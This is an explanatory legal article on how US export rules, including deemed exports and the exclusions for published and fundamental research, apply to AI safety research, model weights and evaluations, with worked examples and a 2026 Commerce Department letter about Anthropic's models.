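# How US export controls and deemed-export rules apply to AI safety research

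## How can sharing research count as an export?

Export controls are laws that limit what may leave a country, who may receive it and what they may do with it. In the United States, the main rules for commercial products are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), Parts 730 to 774 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces them. The EAR cover not only goods such as machine tools and computer chips but also software and technical information, so a person can export something without shipping anything. An email to a co-author in London may be an export, and so may a conversation in a San Francisco office with a colleague on a work visa.

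That matters for AI safety research (work on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and reducing the harm they could do) because nearly everything the field produces is information. Most of it needs no export licence, for reasons that depend on a few definitions and the order in which an exporter applies them.

BIS draws its power mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act covers all items that are neither exempt nor under the overriding jurisdiction of another agency, according to Mondaq's *Overview & Structure of U.S. Export Controls*. The regulations are older than the act, and their section on legal authority, BIS's *15 C.F.R. § 730.2*, still names the Export Administration Act of 1979, a temporary law. When that law lapsed, presidents kept the regulations in force by executive order, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. More recent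 documents put ECRA first, as BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a regulation of January 2025, does in its list of authorities.

### What the regulations cover

The EAR, often called the "dual-use" rules, cover products with both civil and military applications, purely civilian items, and some military items that do not warrant the stricter rules for arms. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, the regulations apply to every item in the United States, every item of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American components or technology, unless an exclusion applies. That includes a laptop in Oakland and, usually, an unpublished training script stored on it.

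Research that is "subject to the EAR" falls within the regulations' jurisdiction, but exporting it needs a licence only if another provision requires one. BIS says that "a relatively small percentage" of exports require a licence application.

"Item" covers commodities (physical goods), software and technology. The glossary of the EAR, BIS's *Part 772*, defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as installing and repairing it. The information can take any form, including a blueprint or a spoken explanation. For example, if a lab has written a program to monitor its AI agents, the unpublished design document for that program is technology, since an outsider would need it to build the same program.

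Information that does not meet this definition is outside the EAR, so what the rules cover depends heavily on the word "necessary". The control list, where BIS names the items it wants to watch closely, often uses the narrower word "required". BIS illustrates "required" with a product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three production techniques together get the product to 399 MHz, and adding two more takes it past 400. Only the last two are "required" technology, because they are peculiarly responsible for the performance that BIS controls.

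Software is a collection of one or more programs fixed in some tangible medium. An evaluation harness, a script that gives a model test questions and scores its replies, is software. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fit the definition less easily because they are not a program in the ordinary sense. BIS classified weights as technology when it wrote a control for them in 2025.

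Revealing technology or source code to a foreign person is called a release. It can happen through inspection, as when a visiting researcher reads unpublished training code on someone's screen, or through a spoken or written exchange. If the foreign person is in the United States, BIS treats the release as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and calls it a deemed export. This applies to source code, which people can read, but not to object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

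Under BIS's rules, a lab can send unclassified files through foreign servers without exporting them if it encrypts them end to end to a set standard and does not intentionally store them in a country under a US arms embargo. However, if the lab knows that sharing the decryption key or password will lead to a release that needs a licence, it needs a comparable authorisation to share it.

An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is the code of an entry on the control list. The first digit gives one of ten categories, and the letter after it gives the type of item. In 4E091, the entry for model weights, 4 stands for computers and E for technology. In 3A090, an entry for advanced chips, 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. Each entry lists the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, which determine which destinations need a licence. Anything that is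 subject to the EAR but has no entry is labelled EAR99, which BIS's *Part 732*, the user's guide to the regulations, calls a "basket". The evaluation harness would normally be classified as EAR99 if its owner kept it private.

### The order of analysis

The guide in Part 732 has steps numbered up to 29, and BIS's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) shows the main ones on one page. For research, they amount to three questions.

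The first question is whether the information is subject to the EAR. Information leaving the United States is subject to the EAR unless another agency has exclusive jurisdiction over it, or it is publicly available or otherwise excluded. If it is outside the EAR, BIS imposes no further obligations, except that Americans may not support certain weapons-proliferation and military-intelligence activities, even with public information.

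If the information is subject to the EAR, the next step is to classify it. Exporters may do this themselves, and they bear the risk of getting it wrong. They can also ask BIS, which has a duty to answer, but they may not rely on its classification as a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR.

Finally, the exporter checks whether the destination, recipient or end use requires a licence. For an item with an ECCN, the exporter looks up the reason for control on a chart of countries, and an X in the box means that a licence is required unless an exception applies. EAR99 items do not need to be checked against the chart, but they are still covered by the prohibitions that apply to everything subject to the EAR, including those on embargoed destinations, people under a denial order and forbidden end uses.

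Most disputes about research concern the first of these questions, because that is where the regulations make exclusions for research. BIS excludes published information, the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, teaching in catalogue courses, and the contents of patents. The later steps, including classification and the country chart, have no comparable exclusions. The exclusions apply whoever the reader is and cover nearly every subject, though some published encryption software and ready-to-run files, posted online, for making certain firearms stay within the EAR. A paper on a public website is outside the EAR whether the reader is in Toronto or Beijing, so it does not need to be classified. Much of the research that does fall within the EAR has no entry on the control list, so there is little to decide in the remaining steps.

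### The Anthropic letter of June 2026

A 2026 dispute showed how much the scope of a licence requirement can matter. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Commerce uses this kind of letter, called an "is-informed" letter, to tell one company that particular exports need a licence, regardless of the control list. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.

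The letter's legal basis was a section of ECRA about emerging technologies and an EAR provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. On 26 June Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

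Mayer Brown, a law firm, raised two doubts. First, technology has to be information for developing, producing or using some item, and the letter did not identify the item for which the models were necessary. (The EAR list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and does not refer to AI models.) Second, using a model over the internet may not be an export. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

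The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the status of a prompt and its reply as unsettled, and the withdrawal did not settle it. This matters a great deal for safety work, because when a tester in Berlin probes an American model through its ordinary interface, every session is an export under the letter's reasoning but not under that of the old opinions.

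In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on remote use of advanced AI chips and servers. The rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting machines in third countries. The announcement is about computing power and does not mention querying a model.

### What safety researchers produce

AI safety research usually produces papers, code, datasets, evaluation results, model weights and unwritten know-how. Of these, only weights have had their own control-list entry. In January 2025, BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the threshold was more than 10^26 training operations, which BIS used as a proxy for a model's capability. The Trump administration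 then adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, though the glossary still referred readers to 4E091 in August 2026.

The other products can still fall under an entry that BIS wrote for another purpose. These may include code with strong encryption, hacking tools from a cybersecurity test, or a model's answer that explains how to make a listed pathogen. The entry applies because of the encryption, the tool or the pathogen, regardless of whether the work was AI safety research.

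Evaluation results are the hardest to classify. A bare score, such as 43 per cent on a question set, is probably not technology, because it is hardly necessary for building or running anything. But BIS defines "development" to include the testing of prototypes, and "production" to include testing and quality assurance. A detailed private report on where an unreleased model fails, and what training change would fix it, looks much more like development technology than the score does.

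### Arms rules, sanctions and classification

The EAR are separate from other US limits on sharing information, and complying with one set of rules does not ensure compliance with the others. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List, along with related technical data and services. Missile guidance software would fall under the ITAR, and BIS has no jurisdiction over anything the ITAR control exclusively. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions, which depend mainly on who the other party is and so can block a dealing whose technical content is harmless. The government can also classify information as secret, which keeps it from anyone without a clearance, including Americans, whereas the EAR do not restrict sharing between Americans within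 the US.

### One method, three steps

Suppose a researcher at a company in San Francisco works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. She has found a way to locate the internal signals that accompany a deceptive answer and retrain the model to weaken them. She wants to email an unpublished memo and script on this work to a colleague at a university in Toronto.

The first question is whether the memo is subject to the EAR, since no other agency has jurisdiction over it. If the company leaves her free to publish and she intends to, the exclusion for fundamental research may well apply, and the memo would then fall outside the EAR. If the company instead decides to keep the method as a trade secret, a note in BIS's rules brings the research results within the EAR, provided they are otherwise the kind of thing the EAR cover. The memo probably is, because it explains how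 to modify a model, and BIS treats a modified design as a new item and information about the modification as technology for developing it. This assumes that a model is an item, most likely software, which is close to the point that Mayer Brown found unclear. A memo reporting only that such signals exist would be easier to keep outside the EAR.

The memo and script are simpler to classify. Both are EAR99, because no entry on the control list covers interpretability, the script contains no encryption, and the e-mail has no weights attached. The script runs on chips that BIS controls, but it is not "required" technology for them because it is not responsible for the characteristics that make them controlled. If she had attached the weights of a closed model above the 2025 threshold, the company would have had to deal with 4E091 and decide how far it could rely on a policy of non-enforcement.

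The remaining checks are the destination, the recipient and the end use. Canada is not under embargo. The company checks that neither the colleague nor the university is under a denial order or on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items subject to the EAR. It has no reason to suspect a weapons or military-intelligence use and has received no letter from Commerce, so she can send the e-mail without a licence. If the colleague worked in Havana, the embargo on Cuba would apply to the same EAR99 memo, and the company would have to find an exception or apply for a licence.

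## When is a published paper, dataset or code release outside the rules?

If the researcher in San Francisco had first posted her memo and script on a public website, she could have avoided most of that analysis, even for a colleague in Havana.

Section 734.3(b)(3) lists the information and software that are not subject to the EAR, starting with published material, which section 734.7 defines. The list also has a few exclusions that seldom come up, such as those for non-proprietary descriptions of systems and certain aerospace telemetry. Another covers information shared in a "standards-related activity", on conditions set out in another section, and could help people who draft AI testing standards with foreign engineers.

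### What "published" means

The present definition dates from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section then gives examples:

- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the information
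- libraries and other public collections
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or exhibition that the interested public can generally attend
- public dissemination in any form, including a post on an open website
- manuscripts and similar material on their way to publication

The rule introduces these examples with "such as", so other routes can count too. A post on a safety researcher's personal blog is enough, without a journal or peer review. A talk at an invitation-only workshop does not fit the conference example, but if the organisers put the recording online for everyone, its contents are published from then on.

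Section 734.7 does not define "restrictions upon its further dissemination", and the phrase causes most of the difficulty in practice. The natural reading is that it covers confidentiality terms, which let a reader learn something but not tell others. It cannot refer to ordinary copyright. Most subscription journals forbid readers to repost articles, and if that disqualified a paper, the first example on the list would exclude nearly everything it seems meant to cover. Charging for access does not disqualify a paper either, since the subscription example expressly allows for purchase.

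BIS used to print questions and answers on these points as a supplement to Part 734. They are no longer in the regulations and interpret older wording, but they show how the agency thought about borderline cases. In one, someone wanted to send a copy of their doctoral thesis abroad. BIS did not regard the thesis as publicly available if it was not readily available in the university's library, even if a determined person might get to see a copy somewhere in the institution.

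An AI company's paper and a university's paper have the same status once they are online, because the author's employer makes no difference in itself. According to *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a researcher did not need a licence if a planned publication would make the results public, wherever the research took place. That answer would change if an employer or sponsor had restricted publication.

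Nor does section 734.7 have a carve-out for dangerous AI research, although developers of dangerous-capability tests may have other reasons to hold material back.

The definition applies to material that someone "has" made available. If an author sends a private copy of a file abroad in March with no plan to publish it, posting the file in June does not change the status of the copy sent in March. The wording also suggests that a file remains published after its author takes it down, at least in the version that was public, though section 734.7 does not directly address withdrawal.

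### Drafts sent out before publication

Researchers usually share their work before publication, and the last example in section 734.7 allows for this. It covers submitting a manuscript, presentation, computer-readable dataset, formula, image, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge", provided the author intends the information to become public if a publisher or conference accepts it. The submission may go to domestic or foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers of journals, magazines, newspapers or trade publications; to researchers conducting fundamental research; or to organisers of open conferences and other open gatherings.

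So an author in Berkeley can send a draft on detecting deception in language models, with its dataset, to a co-author in Beijing and then to a journal in London, and neither step is subject to the EAR. Under the old supplement, sending a paper to the editors of a foreign journal was also not subject to the EAR, even though they might reject it, because the author was submitting it in the hope of publication.

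Even if the paper is rejected, the submission was still outside the EAR because the author intended to publish at the time. But if the company then decides to keep the method to itself, any later sharing needs some other basis, because nobody intends to make the information public anymore.

The example also covers only information that the author means to publish. This matters for AI evaluations because authors often describe a test but withhold its questions so that developers cannot train their models on them. If the authors plan never to publish the questions, the example covers sending a reviewer the manuscript but not the questions.

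Some common practices in AI fit the wording badly. For example, a company may send a draft report to a dozen outside experts for comments before posting it on its own website. The company intends to publish, but no editor or organiser will "accept" the report, and some of the experts may be policy advisers or product engineers rather than co-authors, reviewers or fundamental researchers. The company can argue that the list in section 734.7 only gives examples, and that sending out the draft is the same kind of sharing. It may have a better argument under the separate exclusion for fundamental research, which can cover results before anyone has written them up.

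Code and weights raise a smaller doubt, because the list of things an author may submit does not mention them. A script that reproduces a paper's figures is easy to describe as an algorithm or another representation of knowledge, but weights are harder to describe that way because they are a file of several hundred billion numbers. Still, BIS classified weights as technology in 2025, and the EAR defines technology as information.

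### Preprints and public code

A preprint on arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, is outside the EAR. Anyone can open it without an account, so it fits the example of posts on public websites. This is true whether or not a journal ever accepts the paper.

The same goes for code in a public repository, a shared folder that records each version of a program. The exclusion covers only the files and versions that the public can see, not a private branch where the team is working on the next version or a model file that the public code downloads from a password-protected company server. Most open-source licences expressly let users redistribute the code, so there is little room to argue that sharing it is restricted. Code posted without a licence gives readers no clear permission to copy it, but it is probably still published, for the same reason that a copyrighted journal article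 is.

### Openly posted weights

Weights that anyone can download and pass on are also outside the EAR. Lawyers disagree about whether a model is technology, software or neither, but section 734.7 applies to both technology and software, so the choice between those two makes no difference here.

BIS reached the same outcome in its diffusion rule of January 2025, writing that it would not require a licence to export the weights of open-weight models, "consistent with its general practice". The rule's entry for weights did not control weights published within the meaning of section 734.7(a), according to a note quoted in *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has since deleted the entry, which also removed the note. The deletion does not affect open weights, because section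 734.7 applies whatever the control list contains.

Whether an open-weight model counts as published may depend on the terms its developer attaches. *The open weight paradox* treats all such models, including Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, as published automatically. A ban on using a model for surveillance limits what people do with it, not who may have it. A term that lets users pass the weights on only to people who accept the same conditions comes closer to restricting dissemination. BIS's treatment of encryption code suggests a generous reading of "published". Under *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, source code can be publicly available even if its owner requires a fee or royalty from companies that sell products based on it. However, that provision covers only encryption, and it concerns payment rather than redistribution.

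Official attitudes to open weights have changed more than the definition has. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that policymakers had been debating a ban on open-weight models a year earlier and that the Trump administration had changed course. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) took this to mean that the administration opposed export controls on such models. According to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), both the American and Chinese governments had signalled by July 2026 that they planned to restrict open-weight models. Uren expected the US government to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. A listing restricts what a company may receive from the United States, but would not by itself stop an American lab from posting weights for everyone.

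None of these statements changes the text of section 734.7, which still defined "published" broadly in August 2026. BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes changes for data centres and chips and the formal end of the diffusion rule, but no change to that definition. In any case, a government that wanted to restrict open weights would have to act before their release. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

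### Models that people can use but not download

During the dispute over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, a Harvard Law Review essay described section 734.7 as an exception for widely disseminated software and called it a "plausible out" for the company.

The wording is narrower than that. Before the June letter, members of the public could send prompts to Fable, but Anthropic had not given them the model's weights or source code. The same essay also argues that access to Fable is not a "release" of the model, because users never see its weights, architecture or code. The two arguments are hard to combine, because if answering a prompt does not reveal the model, then answering prompts from millions of people does not publish it. Anthropic's better defence was that it had exported nothing. However, a user who posts one of the model's answers on a public website has published that answer.

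### Gated downloads

Many AI developers put a form between the public and a file. Whether the file counts as published depends on what the form does.

If a lab asks visitors for an email address and then lets everyone download the dataset, there is a good argument that the dataset is published, because this looks like a subscription "available without restriction to any individual". Some universities are stricter. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* refers to a website the public can reach "with no access controls", and Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists "unrestricted public websites". These guides are for the universities' own staff and do not bind BIS. The regulation refers to sites available to the public and does not mention access controls, but a cautious lab could remove the doubt by dropping the form.

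If the lab reads each application and turns some people down, the dataset is available only to those it approves rather than to the public, and the lab should treat it as subject to the EAR. The case for doing so is even stronger if successful applicants must promise not to share the file, because that plainly restricts further dissemination. The hardest case is a lab that reviews applications but approves almost everyone. Section 734.7 sets no percentage at which a screened group becomes the public. Relying on the exclusion would be unwise, since the lab can still refuse applicants.

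Most gated safety datasets would be EAR99, so the lab could send them to most countries without a licence, but it would still have to check who the applicants are and where they are. It would have no export-control obligations if it posted the same dataset publicly. The rule makes sense as a protection for public information, but it gives labs a reason not to screen applicants, even when a dataset could help someone do harm.

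A lab in doubt can ask BIS for help under a procedure mentioned in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). But neither BIS's advisory opinions nor its classifications settle whether an item is subject to the EAR, which is the main question for a lab offering a gated download.

### Reports shared with selected labs

A report sent only to a few chosen companies does not count as published. Suppose an evaluation group finds a way to make several models ignore their safety training and sends a confidential report to the five affected developers. The report fails both parts of the definition because its recipients are a small, selected group and may not pass it on. Sending it to fifty developers on the same terms would not change this.

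The report is then subject to the EAR if it contains technology. Instructions for retraining the models probably count as technology, but a bare warning might not. The report would normally be EAR99, and sending it to a developer in London would not need a licence.

The answer changes if the group is circulating a draft paper. In many coordinated disclosures, the researchers tell the developers privately, give them some weeks to fix the problem and then publish. If the paper is intended for a journal or open conference, a copy sent to a co-author or reviewer is outside the EAR. The status of a copy sent to a company's security team is less certain, because the team's members may not be conducting fundamental research and the purpose is to repair a product. A firm intention to publish helps the researchers here, and they would do well to record it in the email that carries the draft. However,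 if the public version will leave out the working attack, the plan to publish the rest does not protect the passages they intend to withhold.

### Encryption source code

Encryption software has its own rules, under ECCN 5D002. BIS controls it because it can keep information secret, not because of any ideas the code may convey. As a result, a printed book containing encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is, unless it meets further conditions.

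Under section 742.15(b), publicly available encryption source code classified under 5D002 is not subject to the EAR, and the author has to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". Section 734.7 suggests stricter conditions. Read alone, its paragraph on encryption seems to release only object code, and only if the matching source code meets the test in section 742.15(b). The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* also concludes that open code implementing standard, public methods needs no notice, while open code with a non-standard method needs an email.

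The email goes to BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, and it either gives the code's web address or attaches a copy. An author who gave an address needs to send a new email only if the code moves, while one who sent a copy must send another whenever the cryptographic functions change. A BIS guidance page describes the notice as if all publicly available encryption source code needed one, but the regulation, which is binding, requires it in fewer cases.

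Alignment code rarely raises the encryption issue. A program that looks for signs of deception inside a model does not encrypt anything. When it downloads a dataset over a secure connection, it normally uses standard software that others wrote and published. Even if the researchers copy a standard encryption library into their public repository, they do not have to file a notice.

The exception could matter for work that combines safety testing with new cryptography. For example, a team might invent an encryption method that lets an outside evaluator test a company's model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions to the company. If the method is non-standard and the team posts the source code, the team must send the email for the code to fall outside the EAR, but it does not have to wait for a licence.

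### What publication does not cover

Publication takes only the published information outside the EAR. A paper may explain how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests but leave out the team's data-cleaning steps, the settings that failed and the adjustments that made the method work on a very large model. If those details are necessary to develop a model, and if a model counts as an item under the EAR, they remain technology subject to the EAR. Likewise, a company that posts a model's weights has not published the code and data it used to train them.

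Private help after publication can reveal unpublished details. If a team in Shenzhen emails the authors because it cannot reproduce their results, the authors can point to an equation in the paper or explain it in simpler words, since that adds no unpublished technology. If they send their private configuration files or work through the team's training run on a call, they may be exporting technology, because the rules cover spoken explanations as well as files. The help would usually be EAR99 and need no licence, but the authors would have to know who the team is and what it is doing. They could avoid most of the problem by answering on the repository's public discussion page, because the answer would then be published, though the ban on supporting weapons and military-intelligence work would still apply.

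The most difficult cases involve people who publish information they had no right to disclose. Section 734.7 does not specify whether a company's secret weights become "published" if an employee posts them on an open website. It covers material that someone has made available to the public without restrictions, and it does not require that person to have had permission. A stranger who later downloads the weights and sends them to a friend abroad therefore has a fair argument that the EAR do not apply. The employee has a weaker argument, because the weights were not public until the upload, and BIS could treat the upload itself as an unauthorised export if the weights needed a licence. The company may also have claims for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets, which do not depend on export law.

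Section 734.7 applies only to unclassified technology and software, so a classified document does not qualify for the exclusion even if it is leaked.

Government funding can come with its own limits on sharing research. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) had a section on federally funded research where the sponsor and researchers had agreed to specific national-security controls. These included a government right to review the work and block publication, and limits on sharing results with people who were not US citizens. The exclusions for published and fundamental research still covered exports that complied with the controls, but not exports that breached them. That section predates BIS's 2016 revision of Part 734, but a researcher who accepts such terms today is still bound by the funding agreement, even after publishing the paper.

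## Does work inside a private AI lab count as fundamental research?

A safety team may work for months before it posts anything online. Until then, the exclusion for published information covers little more than the drafts the team sends to co-authors, reviewers and conference organisers. For everything else, such as a half-finished result that someone explains to a visitor, the team needs the exclusion for fundamental research. That exclusion grew out of a policy for universities, but BIS applies it to companies too. Whether a company's team qualifies depends mostly on whether anyone above the team can stop it from publishing.

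### From the Corson report to the 2016 rule

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from American laboratories. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study, which Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired. His panel found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open science had contributed little of it. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), recommended no restrictions on any university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all of these criteria:

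- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had direct military applications, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other possible sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

AI research would often meet the first criterion today, but it does not meet the last one where a rival country has produced comparable work.

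The panel proposed two controls for government-funded projects that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification. The government could bar nationals of certain countries from taking part, and the funding agency could see manuscripts at the same time as the publisher, with 60 days to ask for changes but no power to order them. The panel advised against using the EAR or the arms rules for these projects.

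In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It set a national policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies are to classify it. The directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. It concerns federally funded research, so it gives no direct protection to a company that pays for its own research.

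The directive allows other restrictions where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described academics' relief but warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. BIS has since taken a broad view of its own powers. When a commenter argued in the 2016 rulemaking that the government could restrict government-funded research only by classifying it, BIS replied that this was incorrect and that it could control unclassified technology under the EAR.

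That rulemaking produced the definition in force today. BIS first proposed the directive's wording and asked whether commenters would prefer a shorter version. Thirteen generally preferred the shorter version, and seven wanted to keep the directive's wording. Twenty commenters objected to the shorter version's term "non-proprietary", mostly because they found it vague, so BIS replaced it with a phrase about restrictions that researchers have accepted. BIS also dropped the references to basic and applied research and added mathematics.

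Another change, the addition of software, matters more for AI. The proposal covered only "technology" that came out of fundamental research, and 32 commenters objected that researchers may write their findings in computer language as well as in English. BIS agreed, but it refused to add physical products.

### What section 734.8 requires

The rule is now section 734.8 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It applies only if the work is fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish the resulting technology or software.

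Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly within the research community. It also requires that the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Under section 734.8, researchers count as intending to publish to the extent that they are free to publish without restriction. A team leader's hope of publishing is therefore not enough if the company's lawyers make the final decision on publication.

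The phrase "arises during" extends the exclusion beyond the finished paper. It can cover an intermediate result, or a working script that one researcher sends to another, as long as nobody has restricted its publication.

The definition does not mention universities. Before 2016, BIS had separate provisions for universities, federal laboratories and businesses. It merged them and removed references to the type of institution unless they made a legal difference. In frequently asked questions (FAQs) that accompanied the change, BIS says that where the research takes place does not matter in principle, and that industry also performs fundamental research.

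BIS presumes that research at an accredited American university is fundamental unless the facts show otherwise. Eleven commenters asked BIS to write this presumption into the regulation, but it declined because the presumption does not change the legal status of any technology. Companies do not get this presumption, so they would benefit from a document showing that their researchers were free to publish.

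An alignment team that really can publish its methods has the stronger argument that its work is research rather than "industrial development", even if the company also uses those methods in a product. NSDD-189 describes industrial development as work whose results organisations ordinarily restrict, and BIS said in 2016 that the core of fundamental research was open publication without restriction. Someone could still argue that a team adjusting a model before its launch is doing industrial development, because it is helping to develop a product. BIS says its definition of fundamental research is fully consistent with NSDD-189, which distinguishes such research from industrial development.

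Whether an institution is academic matters more for teaching than for research. Information that a university releases in a catalogue course is outside the EAR, even when the lecturer describes unpublished laboratory results. BIS says that a company's proprietary course most likely does not qualify, because the company is not an academic institution. The teaching exclusion therefore may not cover a lab's private training programme in alignment.

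Section 734.8 does not limit the exclusion to research conducted in the United States, which matters for American labs with foreign offices. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for its research administrators, says that the exclusion does not cover research conducted abroad. But BIS's example of fundamental research is a joint British and American university project on the Marburg virus, in which the two sides may discuss their methods and results without a licence.

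The arms rules (ITAR) are much narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022) requires fundamental research to take place at "accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S." A private AI lab cannot meet that condition, no matter how freely it publishes. The State Department proposed changes to its definition in 2015, alongside BIS's proposal, but did not adopt them with the 2016 rules.

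Most alignment research contains no data about weapons, so the difference seldom matters. It could matter a great deal to a team that tests whether a model can help design a missile guidance system. If the test materials contain technical data under the ITAR, the company's intention to publish a paper does not exempt them from the ITAR's controls. Some ways of placing information in the public domain under the ITAR, including general public release, also require prior approval from the relevant government agency.

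### Results and inputs

Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research from the EAR. A note to that section leaves out the inputs: if researchers receive technology or software for their project that the EAR already cover, it stays subject to the EAR.

Suppose a chip company gives a safety team unpublished design details of an advanced processor. The team plans to publish research on whether such a chip could reliably report how much AI training it has done. The team's findings can fall outside the EAR, but the design details remain subject to it. If the details needed a licence for China before the project, they still need one during it.

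BIS's 2015 draft of this rule said that inputs were not the results of research unless they had come out of earlier fundamental research. Six commenters complained that this arbitrarily narrowed NSDD-189, and BIS adopted the shorter note instead. The change should not affect the results of earlier fundamental research, because the note applies only to inputs that are subject to the EAR, and those results are not.

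An agreement about publication can change whether the EAR apply to information used in research. In one of the FAQs, a company wants to share proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese national. If the company lets the university publish the information freely, the EAR do not apply to the sharing. If they have agreed not to publish it, the company must classify the information, discuss the nationalities of the people who will see it, and obtain any required licence before sending the information.

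The most important inputs to research inside a private AI lab usually belong to the company. For example, an interpretability team may study the weights of an unreleased model using private training code. Publishing the team's findings does not make the weights or the code a result of fundamental research. The team may therefore be free to discuss its findings with a foreign visitor but still need to consider export law before giving the visitor access to the model.

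The status of retrained models is less clear. If the team trains a closed model to be more honest, the new weights arise during the research, but they also contain most of what the company put into the old ones. The lab can usually avoid this question by asking whether the team may publish the new weights. If the company would never allow that, the weights are subject to the EAR, provided they count as technology or software at all.

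Physical equipment never qualifies as fundamental research. In the Marburg example, the scientists could share their methods freely but needed a licence to send samples of the virus to Britain. Likewise, a lab that ships a server to a research partner in London has to analyse the shipment separately, even if the partners intend to publish everything they learn from using the server.

### A team that is free to publish

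If an alignment team at a private lab studies why models flatter their users, and the team alone decides what to publish, its results are outside the EAR from the moment they arise. The team therefore needs no export licence to discuss them with a foreign colleague in the same office or a professor in Beijing.

BIS accepts that excluding fundamental research from the controls carries a security risk. In its FAQs, a university researcher asks about describing unpublished results to a visiting Chinese expert on advanced materials. BIS answers that the researcher probably needs no licence if the work is fundamental research, but should assume that someone will later debrief the visitor about anything of military value.

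The team will also learn things it never writes up, such as which training settings failed. Section 734.8 appears to cover these, because the team is free to publish them. In an answer about a company researcher, though, BIS mentions both the freedom and the intent to publish. A researcher who wants to send a foreign colleague a long list of failed experiments would have a stronger position if the team planned to post the list, perhaps as an appendix.

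### A team whose papers go through a trade-secret review

Many companies would not give a team that much freedom. A company might read every paper before release to check for trade secrets. Section 734.8 permits this if a sponsor conducts the review "solely" to make sure that the paper does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information the sponsor gave the researchers. A company may also review papers solely to protect patent rights, if the review delays publication only temporarily.

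BIS has published an answer about a scientist who studies high-powered lasers in a corporation's central research laboratory and wants to compare results with a colleague from Vietnam. If the company reviews papers before publication only to protect its patents and the information it supplied, the work may still be fundamental research. If the company can use the review to withhold the results, they are subject to the EAR and the scientist may need a licence.

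An AI lab can find it hard to separate the proprietary information it gave its researchers from the results of their work. A reviewer who removes the size of the company's training dataset from a paper is protecting information that the company supplied. But the reviewer may also remove a training technique that the team itself invented last month. That technique is hard to describe as something the company "furnished to the researchers", and deleting it looks like a decision to keep a research result secret.

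The word "solely" causes another problem, because a company's reviewers may also look for legal risks and bad publicity. If they can block a paper because it shows the company's model deceiving its users, the team is not free to publish, even if the reviewers have never blocked one. On a strict reading, the team's results are then subject to the EAR until the reviewers clear them. This could easily apply to a lab that considers its review a formality.

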